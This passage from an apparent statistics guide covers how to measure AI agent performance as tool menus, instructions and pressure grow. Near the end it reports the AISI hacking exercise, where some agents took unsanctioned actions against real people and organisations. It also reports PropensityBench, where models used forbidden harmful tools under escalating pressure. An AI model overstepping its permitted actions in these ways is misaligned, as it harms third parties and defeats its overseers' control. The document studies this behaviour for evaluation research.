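| Qwen3.7 Flash | 51.4% | −46.5 | −4.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37.5% | −35.1 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.9% | −29.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 30.6% | −26.4 | −4.2 |
| Average of these six | 47.7% | −43.7 | −2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (control) | 4.5% | −2.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna (control) | 0% | −3.1 | −2.1 |

The average effect in the six configurations shrank from −43.7 to −2.7 points (a change of 41.0 points, 95% interval 36.2 to 45.5). When these models had room to finish their reasoning, they did nearly as well with 128 tools as with 8.

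A smaller increase in the cap could have led someone who looked only at success rates to conclude, wrongly, that the cap was unimportant. At 4,096 tokens, GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash still hit the cap in 20 to 25% of their runs with 128 tools, and their average menu effect hardly changed, from −23.6 to −21.3 points. Xu and colleagues avoided this mistake by requiring that fewer than 5% of runs hit the higher cap before they drew conclusions from it.

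The 12.3-point drop applies to anyone who runs these configurations under the same cap, but it is poor evidence that models can't find the right tool among 128. Most of the drop occurred because the longer menu led some models to reason for longer, and the cap then ended the run. Statisticians call such an intermediate step a mediator. When an effect may depend on a limit set by the harness, the experimenter has to vary the limit as well as the dose and check whether the effect of the dose changes.

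The cap doesn't explain every loss. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points even though only 0.7% of its runs with 128 tools hit the cap. When the menu narrowed, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well with 128 tools as with 8 and never hit the cap, but they lost 16.7 and 11.1 points when the full menu stayed visible. The sixteenfold test used only the narrowing menu, so nobody knows how much of the larger, 17.5-point drop the same change would remove.

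Another limit, on tokens, produced an apparent sharp threshold in a separate test. Agents had to follow a chain of records that took at least 2, 6, 14 or 30 tool calls, and they succeeded in 91.2%, 87.5%, 85.0% and 0% of runs, respectively. The harness capped each run at 128,000 tokens in total. No run with 14 calls exceeded this limit, but 69 of the 80 runs with 30 calls did. Because the experiment didn't vary the limit, we can't tell from the fall to zero how long a chain these agents can follow.

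Xu and colleagues also tried longer menus on ToolSandbox, an existing benchmark with its own grader. Showing all of its tools instead of only the relevant ones changed success by −2.9 points, with an interval of −7.0 to +0.5, and added about 17,000 tokens per run. On this benchmark, the increase in tokens is much clearer than the drop in success, because the interval for success includes zero.

### How certain the average drop is

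The −12.3 figure is the average of 756 paired differences, one for each configuration on each family (21 configurations times 36 families). Each configuration attempted each family under four combinations of the other loads, once with 8 tools and once with 128 under each combination. If it succeeded in all four with 8 tools and in three with 128, its difference for that family is −25 points. Of the 3,024 pairs of runs, 472 went from success with 8 tools to failure with 128, and 101 went from failure to success, so (101 − 472) / 3,024 gives the same −12.3 points.

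These 756 differences aren't independent, because a family with an especially confusing menu may hurt all 21 configurations. The bootstrap therefore resamples whole task families, keeping each family's results for all 21 configurations together. Each sample consists of 36 families drawn at random from the original 36 with replacement, so a family can appear several times or not at all. The 95% interval, from −14.6 to −9.9 points, contains the middle 95% of the average differences from 10,000 such samples.

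Drawing configurations instead of families gives an interval of −19.8 to −5.7 points, three times as wide as the interval from drawing families. Success fell in 34 of the 36 families, but the effects in single configurations ranged from −53.5 to +5.6 points, with a median of only −4.9.

The interval from resampling families shows how much the average for these 21 configurations might change on other tasks of the same kind. The interval from resampling configurations shows how much the average might change with other models on the same tasks, so it is the one to use for a model that wasn't in the study. However, it assumes that the 21 are a random sample of configurations, and ten of them come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither interval accounts for new tasks and new models at the same time.

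The menu effect was also one of eight comparisons, and testing several effects at once raises the risk of a false alarm, as with Chen's six reruns. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next smallest by seven and so on. The experimenter counts effects as significant in that order, stopping before the first one whose multiplied value reaches 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even if the comparisons are related.

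One of the eight results loses statistical significance only because of the correction. The menu effect was 3.0 points less severe when the workflow was long, with an interval of 0.2 to 5.7. Its p-value was the third smallest, so the correction multiplied it by six, giving 0.202.

Whether the effect of record encoding is statistically significant depends on the unit of analysis. Success fell by 3.7 points when the harness returned records in a more compact encoding, and the corrected p-value is 0.003 if the units are families. But the 36 families come from only 12 kinds of request. An exact test on the 12 average differences assumes that, without a real effect, each was equally likely to be positive or negative, and compares the observed result with all 2^12 = 4,096 combinations of signs. This gives a p-value of 0.0098, or 0.068 after correction, which multiplies it by seven because it is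 the second smallest of eight. A bootstrap over the same 12 kinds of request gives 0.002, but bootstraps with so few units tend to give p-values that are too small. The effect of the encoding is therefore somewhat uncertain, while the menu effect remains significant under the exact test because success fell for all 12 kinds of request.

### An average of zero that hides large effects

The workflow load is the number of records the agent has to read, from two to six. Raising it changed success by an average of only +0.8 points (interval −1.2 to +2.8), but Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 30.6 points and HY4 Preview gained 34.7.

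Random variation between identical runs is too small to explain these effects. Each is based on 144 pairs of runs, and even if a rerun flipped half of all outcomes, chance would typically shift the difference by only 5.9 points. The gain is still odd, since more reading should make a task harder. It may arise because the harness allowed only two calls more than the minimum. An agent that habitually checks extra records would then exceed the limit more easily on a short task than on a long one, where it has to read some of those records anyway. Consistent with this, the three largest gains occurred in configurations with low success on the easiest variants.

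The effects differ so much between models that the average mostly reflects which models were in the study. Leaving out HY4 Preview changes the average from +0.8 to −0.9, and weighting the seven organisations equally changes it to +3.8. Someone choosing a model needs the effect for that model, and publishing only the average would wrongly suggest that workflow length makes no difference.

### Filters that hide the right tool

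Developers often avoid long menus by using a filter to show the model only the tools that look relevant, but the filter can also hide a tool the agent needs. Xu and colleagues tested two filters that choose 16 tools from a catalogue of 32 to 2,048. With the largest catalogue, a filter that matched words included all the required tools in 19.4% of cases, compared with 77.8% for one that first picked a service and then ranked its tools. Between the smallest and largest catalogues, success fell by 79.6 points with the word-matching filter and by 21.6 points with the other. A better model can't prevent these losses, because the missing tools aren't on its menu.

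In *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), filtering the tool menu helped on balance in desktop tasks. Agents could always use the mouse and keyboard, and some runs added a set of 158 tools that do in one step what may take several clicks. The filter showed only the tools that suited the current application. With at most 15 steps per task, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7.4% of 361 tasks without the tools, 15.5% with all 158 shown and 20.5% with the filtered set.

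Jia and colleagues attribute the fall from 20.5% to 15.5% to the length of the descriptions, which they say made the model less likely to use tools. Runs also became shorter, averaging 8.8 steps instead of 11.4. A limit in the harness could have ended some of them early, which could be checked by looking at how the runs ended.

They also shuffled the filtered descriptions into random order, and success rose from 20.5% to 22.7%. Shuffling adds and removes no tools, so this gives a rough idea of how much an irrelevant change can affect success. On other desktop tasks, identical runs disagreed on 8 to 14% of outcomes. If the same were true here, the difference between two runs of 361 tasks would have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.0 points. The 2.2-point rise after shuffling is compatible with chance, while the five-point fall is larger than chance would usually produce.

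### The number of tools as a dose

Removing useful tools is harder to measure as a dose than adding useless ones, because a set of tools has no natural order. Suppose an agent has web search, a browser and a code runner. There are eight possible sets of these tools, and the table below gives an invented success rate for each.

| Tools available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Search | 40% |
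| Browser | 40% |
| Code runner | 25% |
| Search and browser | 42% |
| Search and code runner | 50% |
| Browser and code runner | 50% |
| All three | 52% |

The design that needs the fewest runs is nested removal, which means removing the tools one by one in a fixed order. Removing search first lowers success by 2 points, from 52% to 50%, which makes search look nearly useless. Removing it last lowers success by 20 points, from 40% to 20%. Search and the browser can largely replace each other, so removing one matters little unless the other is already gone. Testing all eight sets of tools reveals this overlap, which a single order can't, but the number of sets doubles with every added tool and reaches 1,024 with ten.

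An average marginal contribution summarises what a tool adds across all possible orders. For tool i among n tools, it is

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of tools that come before i in an order, and v is the success rate with a given set. Game theorists call this the Shapley value. Search adds 20 points in the two orders where it comes first, 2 points after the browser alone, 25 after the code runner alone, and 2 in the two orders where it comes last. Its average is (20 + 20 + 2 + 25 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 11.8 points. The browser also gets 11.8 and the code runner 8.3, and together they account for the full 32-point difference between no tools and all three. With many tools, an experimenter can estimate these values from a random sample of orders.

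This average can also mislead, since search adds 2 points when combined with the browser and 25 when combined with the code runner, so it is best reported with that spread. To study the effect of the number of tools, the experimenter can average over all sets of the same size, which gives 20%, 35%, 47% and 52% for zero, one, two and three tools.

### What removing tools did to coding agents

Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, used nested removal on 25 tasks in which an agent repairs faulty software. The full harness gave access to system logs, developers' chat and a ticket database. A smaller version kept only the logs, and the smallest had none of the three. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 tasks with the full harness, 9 with the smaller version and 6 with the smallest. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9, 9 and 5, respectively.

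Iskandar and Gamez conclude that the logs are useful and that chat and tickets are not. The evidence for the logs is a difference of three tasks for one model and four for the other. Even if no task changed in the opposite direction, a sign test would give p-values of 0.25 and 0.125. The evidence is stronger because the difference was in the same direction for both models and a second round gave consistent results, but all the runs used the same 25 tasks. The experiment also covers only three of the eight possible sets. Without runs that have chat or tickets but no logs, it can't show whether those sources could partly replace the logs, as search and the browser do in the invented example.

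They also had a language model judge whether each call had made success more likely, then subtracted the number of calls that hadn't from the number that had. Chat and tickets had negative totals. Unlike an average marginal contribution, this count gives every call equal weight, so a tool would get a negative total if one call to it rescued the task and three others didn't help.

In *Lita*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed tools from a general coding agent. The smallest version had only a terminal, in which the agent can run any command. The next also had the Think and Plan tools, which let the model record its reflections and next steps. The full version added a file editor and a search tool. The table shows the share of programming exercises that each version solved within 50 turns.

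| Model | Terminal only | Terminal, Think and Plan | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.7% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.0% | 51.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% | 68.8% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.7% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% |

For most of these models, success falls when Think and Plan are added and rises when the editor is added. This makes sense if Think and Plan do some harm and the editor helps, but it would be puzzling if only the number of tools mattered. Calls to Think and Plan may use up some of the 50 turns, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding them also lowered the share of exercises solved within the first two test attempts for all six models.

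GPT-5's gain from the full tool set depends heavily on the endpoint. The full set beats the terminal alone by 51 points within the first two test attempts (85.1% solved versus 34.2%), but by only 6.5 points within 50 turns. GPT-5 can manage without an editor if it has time to correct its mistakes.

The Claude models did slightly better with the terminal alone, and Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models need few tools. But these models solved nearly all of the exercises with any set of tools, so extra tools could hardly raise their scores. On the harder tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all five models tested with both sets scored 4 to 16 points higher with the full set than with the terminal alone. The Claude models gained less than the others there too, so stronger models may well depend less on extra tools.

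### Internet access without a comparison

Internet access can also be varied in doses, from no connection, to a list of approved sites, to an open connection. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models, only with an open connection. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

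Ten out of 122 runs is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 14% if the runs were independent. They weren't entirely independent, because some agents found and used accounts and other material that earlier agents had left online, so the interval is probably too narrow. The 8% is also another average over very different models. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none were among the 44 with the other five models.

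This rate alone doesn't measure the effect of internet access, because every agent in the exercise had it. Adding an offline group wouldn't help much, since agents that can't reach the real internet would have a rate of zero by definition. The endpoint has to be something that can happen at every dose, such as any attempt to act outside the stated scope of the exercise. An experimenter could then randomly assign runs of the same task to have no connection, a few simulated sites or a large simulated internet, and wipe everything the agent leaves behind after each run.

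Comparing the 8% with the rate in a different, offline test also wouldn't separate the effect of access from the effects of other conditions. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and faulty prompts led some agents to believe that the exercise had no solution within its scope. The faulty prompts can't be the full explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had the information they needed to solve the exercise as intended. Separating these effects requires an experiment that varies several conditions together, as a later section describes.

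Outside researchers emphasise different aspects of the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses that people had told the agents to hack and had put them in a permissive environment. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, is more worried that agents chose routes nobody had authorised. The ten runs are compatible with both views, and a graded experiment could show how much the environment contributes to this behaviour. AISI is now building finer network controls into its exercises, which would make it easier to set several levels of access.

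## More instructions at once

Instructions are as hard to count as tools, because they differ in difficulty and interfere with each other. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an older experiment in which two models kept to a limit of 79 characters per line in 97% and 99% of their programs when that was the only style rule, but in only 2% and 20% when five more rules were added. All six rules constrain the same lines of code, so nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the models' limits and how much from a harder task.

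Kutomanov therefore designed a test in which all instructions are alike and don't interfere with each other. The model receives a meaningless text of random one-syllable nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", which tells it to replace every "lake" with "stone". No word appears in more than one rule, and a program works out the correct text, so each word that needs replacing is scored as one success or failure.

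Kutomanov tested only GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024, so the method is now more interesting than the scores. The experiment used 2,958 prompts, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words, and produced 642,430 pass-or-fail results.

Accuracy in such a test depends on more than the number of rules. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini made about half of the replacements correctly when the text used only eight different words, and nearly all of them when the text used 64, even though the second text was longer. Kutomanov therefore estimated the effects of five factors together: the number of rules, a rule's position in the list, the share of words to replace, the length of the text and the position of a word in the answer.

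In a third of the prompts, the model lost its place in the text or stopped early. This happened more often in prompts with more rules, but those prompts also tended to have longer texts. After accounting for text length and the share of words to replace, the number of rules made no difference to how often the model lost its place, while doubling the text length multiplied the odds by eleven.

### Measuring the shape before choosing a formula

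Kutomanov's statistical model adds the effects of the factors on the logit, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The logit is 0 at a success rate of 50% and about 2.9 at 95%. The logit can take any value, so adding effects never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.

Kutomanov first divided each factor into bins that double in size (1 rule, 2 rules, 3–4, 5–8 and so on up to 65–128) and estimated a separate effect for each bin. Kutomanov then chose a smooth formula that fits the bins, giving more weight to those with smaller errors. Assuming a straight line for each factor and estimating its slope would be quicker, but the relationship might not be straight.

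The factors' curves have different shapes. For the number of rules, the bins lie close to a straight line, and each doubling lowers the logit by 0.43 ± 0.10 (95% interval), cutting the odds of success by about a third. Position in the list makes almost no difference over the first eight rules, but the 65th to 128th have a logit about 1 lower than the first. The share of words to replace hardly matters until it reaches about one in 16, and then the logit falls steeply. Straight-line fits would have missed the flat start of the last two curves.

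### What a capacity of 37 rules means

Kutomanov uses these effects to calculate an "instruction capacity", the number of rules the model can handle at a 95% success rate. Under the easiest conditions (one rule, the start of a short text and few words to replace), the fitted logit is 18.8. A 95% success rate would correspond to a logit of 2.9 if all prompts were equally hard, but because their difficulty varies, the typical prompt needs a logit of 5.0. The logit can therefore fall by 13.8 before the success rate drops below 95%.

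Each added rule uses up some of this reserve because it lengthens the list and carries its own position penalty. The reserve runs out at 36.6 ± 5.4 rules when estimated from the bins, and at 38.1 ± 6.1 when estimated from the smooth formulas. If every word needs replacing, the capacity falls to about 18 rules.

The two calculations agree well, so the formulas describe the bins accurately. However, Kutomanov's detailed definition makes clear that 37 is not the number of rules at which 5% of replacements fail. The capacity adds up the position costs of all the rules, which account for about 11 of the 13.8. In the fitted model, the only position cost that affects a replacement is that of its own rule. For the last of 37 rules under the easiest conditions, that model gives a logit of 18.8 − 2.2 − 0.6 = 16.0, at which failures almost never happen.

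Those conditions also can't occur with 37 rules. If at most one word in 16 needs replacing, the text must have at least 592 words, and that length alone lowers accuracy. The capacity could still help compare models on the same test, but it is a poor guide to how many rules a prompt can contain.

### Fitting a logistic curve

A more direct method is to fit one curve to the success rates and read off the dose that gives a chosen rate. In an invented experiment, a model writes a short text under 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 rules. Each dose has 50 independent runs, and a run succeeds if the text follows every rule.

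| Rules | Successful runs out of 50 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 96% | 96.8% |
| 8 | 45 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 16 | 36 | 72% | 70.8% |
| 32 | 20 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 64 | 8 | 16% | 16.2% |

The fitted curve is logistic in the logarithm of the dose:

logit(p) = a − b × log2(n),

where n is the number of rules and p is the probability of success. This is the Hill curve from the first section, falling from 100% to 0. The usual way to find a and b is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that would have made the observed counts most probable. Here they are a = 5.934 and b = 1.262, so each doubling of the rules multiplies the odds of success by e^(−1.262) = 0.28.

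The logit is zero at a success rate of 50%, so log2(n) = a/b = 4.70, and n = 2^4.70 = 26 rules. This is the ED50 in both senses, because the curve runs from 100% to 0%.

The interval for the 26 has to take into account the errors in both a and b, which are correlated. With x = a/b, the standard error of x is approximately

√(Var(a) − 2x × Cov(a, b) + x² × Var(b)) / b,

where the variances and the covariance come from the fit. This is the delta method, which Kutomanov also uses. It treats the calculation as a straight line close to the estimate. The standard error here is 0.135 doublings, so the 95% interval for x runs from 4.44 to 4.97, and the interval for the number of rules from about 22 to 31. It would be wider if the 50 runs were repeats of a few tasks.

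Sometimes no best fit exists. If every run had succeeded with up to 16 rules and every run had failed with 32 or more, a steeper curve would always fit better, and b would grow without limit. The ED50 could then be anywhere between 16 and 32. A Hill curve with an unknown upper level has a similar problem when the response is still rising in a straight line at the highest dose, because the fit can keep improving as Emax and ED50 both grow without limit. Kutomanov had the first problem with texts of up to 40 words, where GPT-4o mini made no mistakes, and left those bins out of the fit.

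### Assuming only that the curve never rises

Isotonic regression makes a much weaker assumption than the logistic curve, only that the success rate never rises as the dose grows. It finds the best-fitting rates that meet this condition. If a higher dose does better than a lower one, the method replaces both rates with their average. For example, if the runs with 8 and 16 rules had produced 38 and 42 successes, both would get a fitted rate of 80%. If the average is still out of order with its neighbours, the method keeps averaging.

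The success rates in the table fall at every step, so isotonic regression leaves them unchanged. It places the ED50 between 16 rules (72%) and 32 rules (40%). If we also assume a straight line between those two points on the logarithmic axis, the ED50 is about 26 rules.

With 16 rules, the 95% interval for the success rate is 58 to 83%, so the ED50 must be higher than 16. With 32 rules, the interval is 28 to 54%, so the true rate could still be above 50%. The rate is clearly below 50% only with 64 rules. Without assuming a shape for the curve, these data therefore show only that the ED50 lies between 16 and 64. The narrower interval of 22 to 31 depends on the logistic curve being right.

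Even the assumption that a curve never rises can fail. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. Claude 4.7 Opus satisfied 78.9% of constraints when there was one, 84.8% when there were three and 66.3% when there were eight. Isotonic regression would remove the initial rise. Kutomanov regards any improvement under a larger load as a reason to look for an error in the statistical model. That is sensible for replacing words, but for other tasks it could lead researchers to dismiss a real effect. A later section describes how to test whether such rises exceed noise.

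### Tests for a trend

The Cochran-Armitage test checks whether a success rate tends to rise or fall with the dose. It gives each dose a weight w that increases in equal steps, here −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and calculates

Z = Σ w × y / √(50 × p̄ × (1 − p̄) × Σ w²),

where y is the number of successes at a dose and p̄ is the overall success rate. If the dose has no effect, Z will usually lie between −2 and 2. For the invented data, Σ w × y = −105 and p̄ = 0.628, so Z = −9.7, which is overwhelming evidence of a decline.

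The test can miss a curve that rises and then falls. Suppose the successes had been 20, 35, 40, 35 and 20. The success rate doubles from 40% to 80% and then returns to 40%, but the rise and fall cancel, so Z is exactly zero. A test for any difference among the five rates would detect the change (p < 0.0001), but wouldn't identify its shape.

MCP-Mod, short for "multiple comparison procedures and modelling", is a method from drug trials that deals with both problems. Before seeing the data, the experimenter lists several plausible shapes for the curve and gives each its own weights. The weights for a curve that rises and then falls could be −2, 1, 2, 1 and −2, which give Z = 5.4 for the second set of data. Because the experimenter tests several shapes at once, the cutoff rises from the usual 1.96 to 2.24 for these two sets of weights.

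Earlier experiments can suggest which shapes to list. Kutomanov reviews a 2025 study in which 20 models had to include 10 to 500 specified words in a business report. Two reasoning models were nearly flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. Other models got worse at a steady rate or fastest at the beginning.

In its second stage, MCP-Mod fits a curve for each shape that passed the test, then picks the best one or averages them. For the data in the table, one alternative to the logistic curve is p = r^n, which assumes that the model follows each rule with the same probability r, whatever the number of rules n. The best fit is r = 0.976, and the curve reaches 50% at 28.6 rules. It predicts success rates of 91, 82, 68, 46 and 21%. This fits the data less well than the logistic curve, but a goodness-of-fit test doesn't reject it (p-value of about 0.2).

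The usual weights for averaging come from AIC, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. They are 89% for the logistic curve and 11% for the alternative, which gives an average ED50 of 26.3 rules. Averaging hardly changes the estimate, but the two curves imply very different explanations for the fall in success. Under the alternative, adding rules doesn't change the model's reliability on any single rule, and success falls only because there are more rules to break.

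### Where to place the doses

If the invented experiment had stopped at 16 rules, the logistic fit would have put the ED50 at 28.5 rules. This looks impressively close to 26, but the delta method now gives an interval of 15 to 54. Even that is misleading, because the straight-line approximation works badly so far from the data. Fieller's method, which looks for all the doses at which a success rate of 50% is compatible with the fit, gives 19 to 132. (With all five doses it gives 22 to 32, almost the same as the delta method.)

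Both intervals also assume that the logistic curve continues beyond 16 rules. If the success rate levelled off at 60% instead, there would be no ED50. An ED50 outside the tested range is therefore an extrapolation, and a study should label it as one. Kutomanov estimates that GPT-4o mini's success rate would fall to 50% at about word 11,890 of an answer, and labels this an extrapolation because the longest text had 10,240 words.

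Doses at which nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail also give little information about the ED50. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. For three of the models, the table shows the share of essays that followed every rule, based on 160 essays per model at each dose.

| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
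|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 120 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 160 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scores at half of the doses are at or near zero, so on this endpoint those doses can't distinguish a model that is overloaded at 80 rules from one that would fail at 160. For all three models, the 50% point lies between 20 and 40 rules, and doses of 14, 28 and 57 rules would have located it better than 80, 120 and 160. The high doses are still useful for measuring how many individual rules the models follow.

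In theory, a logistic curve is best measured with half of the runs at a dose where about 82% succeed and half at a dose where about 18% do. In the invented experiment these doses are 11 and 61 rules. But spreading the 250 runs over five doses makes the interval for the ED50 only slightly wider than dividing them between these two, and it allows a check of whether the curve is logistic, which two doses can't provide. When nobody knows where the curve falls, a small pilot with widely spaced doses can find the region, and most of the runs can go there.

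### Thresholds created by the metric

Suppose a model follows each rule with probability 0.98, independently of the others and regardless of how many there are. Its average compliance per rule stays at 98% as rules are added, but its probability of following all n rules is 0.98^n, which falls as n grows.

| Rules | Average share of rules followed | Runs that follow all rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
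| 10 | 98% | 82% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% |
| 100 | 98% | 13% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% |

Plotted on a logarithmic axis, the last column looks as if the model performs well at first and then breaks down. The ED50 is 34 rules, and raising the reliability per rule from 98% to 99% would roughly double it to 69. A pass mark can make the drop even sharper. If a run with 100 rules passes when it follows at least 90, a fall in reliability per rule from 95% to 85% lowers the pass rate from 99% to 10%.

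An average can also hide a decline. In Eliav's experiment, every prompt includes five rules about the structure of the essay, which are harder to follow than the rules about words. They make up half of the rules in a prompt with 10, but only 3% in a prompt with 160. If a model followed 90% of the hard rules and 99% of the easy ones at every dose, its average would rise from 94.5% to 98.7%, which could hide a real loss of reliability. Eliav therefore uses the share of essays that follow every rule as the main measure.

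On that measure, the drop for Sonnet 5 is too large to come from the metric alone. If its reliability per rule had stayed the same as with 10 rules, about 77% of essays would have followed all 40 rules (0.938^4), but only 24% did, even though the added rules were easier on average. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses track of rules, because fitting many required words into one short essay is harder in itself.

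Vasileva attributes the decline in the constraint experiment mainly to probabilities multiplying as constraints are added. With eight constraints, the 15 models satisfied 41% of them on average, but all eight in only 5.7% of answers. Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent because the average correlation between pairs of constraints was only 0.067.

But if success on each constraint were independent, the figure would be much lower than 5.7%. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives 0.08%, and calculating each model separately and then averaging gives 1.5%. Even small correlations add up over the 28 pairs among eight constraints, and some prompts are easier than others. In another of Vasileva's tests, allowing five attempts raised success by only about two-fifths as much as independent attempts would have, because the same prompts kept failing. Success on all constraints falls so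 fast because the probabilities multiply, but the product of the averages is a poor estimate of how far it falls.

Averaging over models also hides differences in the shape of the curve. Vasileva fitted the average share of constraints satisfied for k = 1 to 8 constraints with 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1), which predicted the averages for 9 to 12 constraints to within about 0.2 percentage points. But the same kind of curve fits GPT-5.5 badly. With its own decay factor of 0.973, it would fall from 98.4% with one constraint to about 73% with twelve, but it fell to 53%. Adding a third parameter for a lower limit didn't help, because twelve data points were too few to estimate it reliably. The estimated limit was 0% in most checks that left out one point, but 9.4% when k = 1 was left out.

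How the answers are checked can also shift the curve. In an older experiment that Kutomanov cites, 21% of answers were counted as following all ten instructions when a program checked them, and 66% when a language model judged them. With the language model as judge, the ED50 would have appeared to be above ten instructions.

For these reasons, thresholds from different studies aren't comparable. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in Vasileva's test, satisfied all constraints in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven. Sonnet 5 fell below half between 20 and 40 of Eliav's rules, and the much older GPT-4o mini has a capacity of 37 of Kutomanov's. The three studies used different kinds of instruction and defined success differently, so these numbers don't show that GPT-4o mini is better at following instructions.

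Limits in the test harness also shift these thresholds, as they did with long tool menus. When Vasileva raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's output token limit, the number of constraints at which it failed more than half the time rose from three to five. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth to second among the 15 models when its limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

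## Pressure and other circumstances that lead agents to break rules

An agent can also break a rule that it could easily have kept. Pressure from a manager, a threat to replace the agent or a prompt urging it to act alone may make this more likely. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), cited in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), criticised research on such behaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. Since then, one large experiment has raised the pressure step by step within a single run, and another has varied twelve circumstances independently of each other.

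### Twelve levels of pressure in one run

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 979 simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (AI systems that copy themselves or extend their own reach). Each task gives the agent two tools for reaching the goal. The instructions permit one, forbid the other and describe the harm the forbidden tool would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, which the agent learns isn't its own fault, so the agent can finish the task only by using the forbidden tool.

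The agent first gets up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives up to 12 messages of rising intensity, with up to 12 more turns after each. The senders become more senior, from automated systems to board members. All messages in a run apply the same kind of pressure, which can be a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, a threat to the agent's own operation, the prospect of more power, or weaker oversight. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool, or after the turns that follow the twelfth message if it never does.

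The table shows the share of runs in which each model used the forbidden tool. In the last column, that tool had a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure | By level 12 | By level 12, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
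| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When asked, the models said that the forbidden tool was off limits in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rule can't explain these rates. The average rate varied little with the kind of pressure, from 42.8% for the prospect of power to 49.0% for financial losses.

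For some models, the tool's name mattered more than the pressure. Giving the tool a harmless name raised o4-mini's rate of using it from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the description and warnings stayed the same. Even before any pressure message, o4-mini used the harmlessly named tool in about 33% of runs. The comparison between names is sound because both versions came with the same messages and number of turns.

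### More pressure or more chances

The comparison between no pressure and level 12 is less sound, because an agent that reaches level 12 has also had many more chances to use the forbidden tool. If each message had a 5% chance of triggering misuse, however strong it was, 1 − 0.95^12 = 46% of runs would have ended in misuse by the twelfth message. This equals GPT-4o's rate at full pressure, even though the strength of the messages has no effect in this example.

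A run also continues after the agent gives up. GPT-4o declared that it wouldn't continue at about half of the levels, but it was sent the next message anyway. Like forced titration in medicine, this design confounds the effect of the level with the effects of everything else that accumulates during a run, such as errors, turns and earlier messages.

The step-by-step rates contain more information. Let h_j be the probability that a run which has reached level j without misuse has its first misuse there. Statisticians call this the hazard. The share of runs with any misuse by level k is then

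F(k) = 1 − Π (1 − h_j),

where the product runs over all levels from 0 to k. The published results allow an approximate calculation of h_j. To get F(j), multiply a model's overall misuse rate by the share of its misuses that had occurred by level j. The step rate is then [F(j) − F(j − 1)] / [1 − F(j − 1)].

| Model | No pressure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
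| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 28.3% | 29.3% | 19.3% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 33.9% | 25.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| o3 | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

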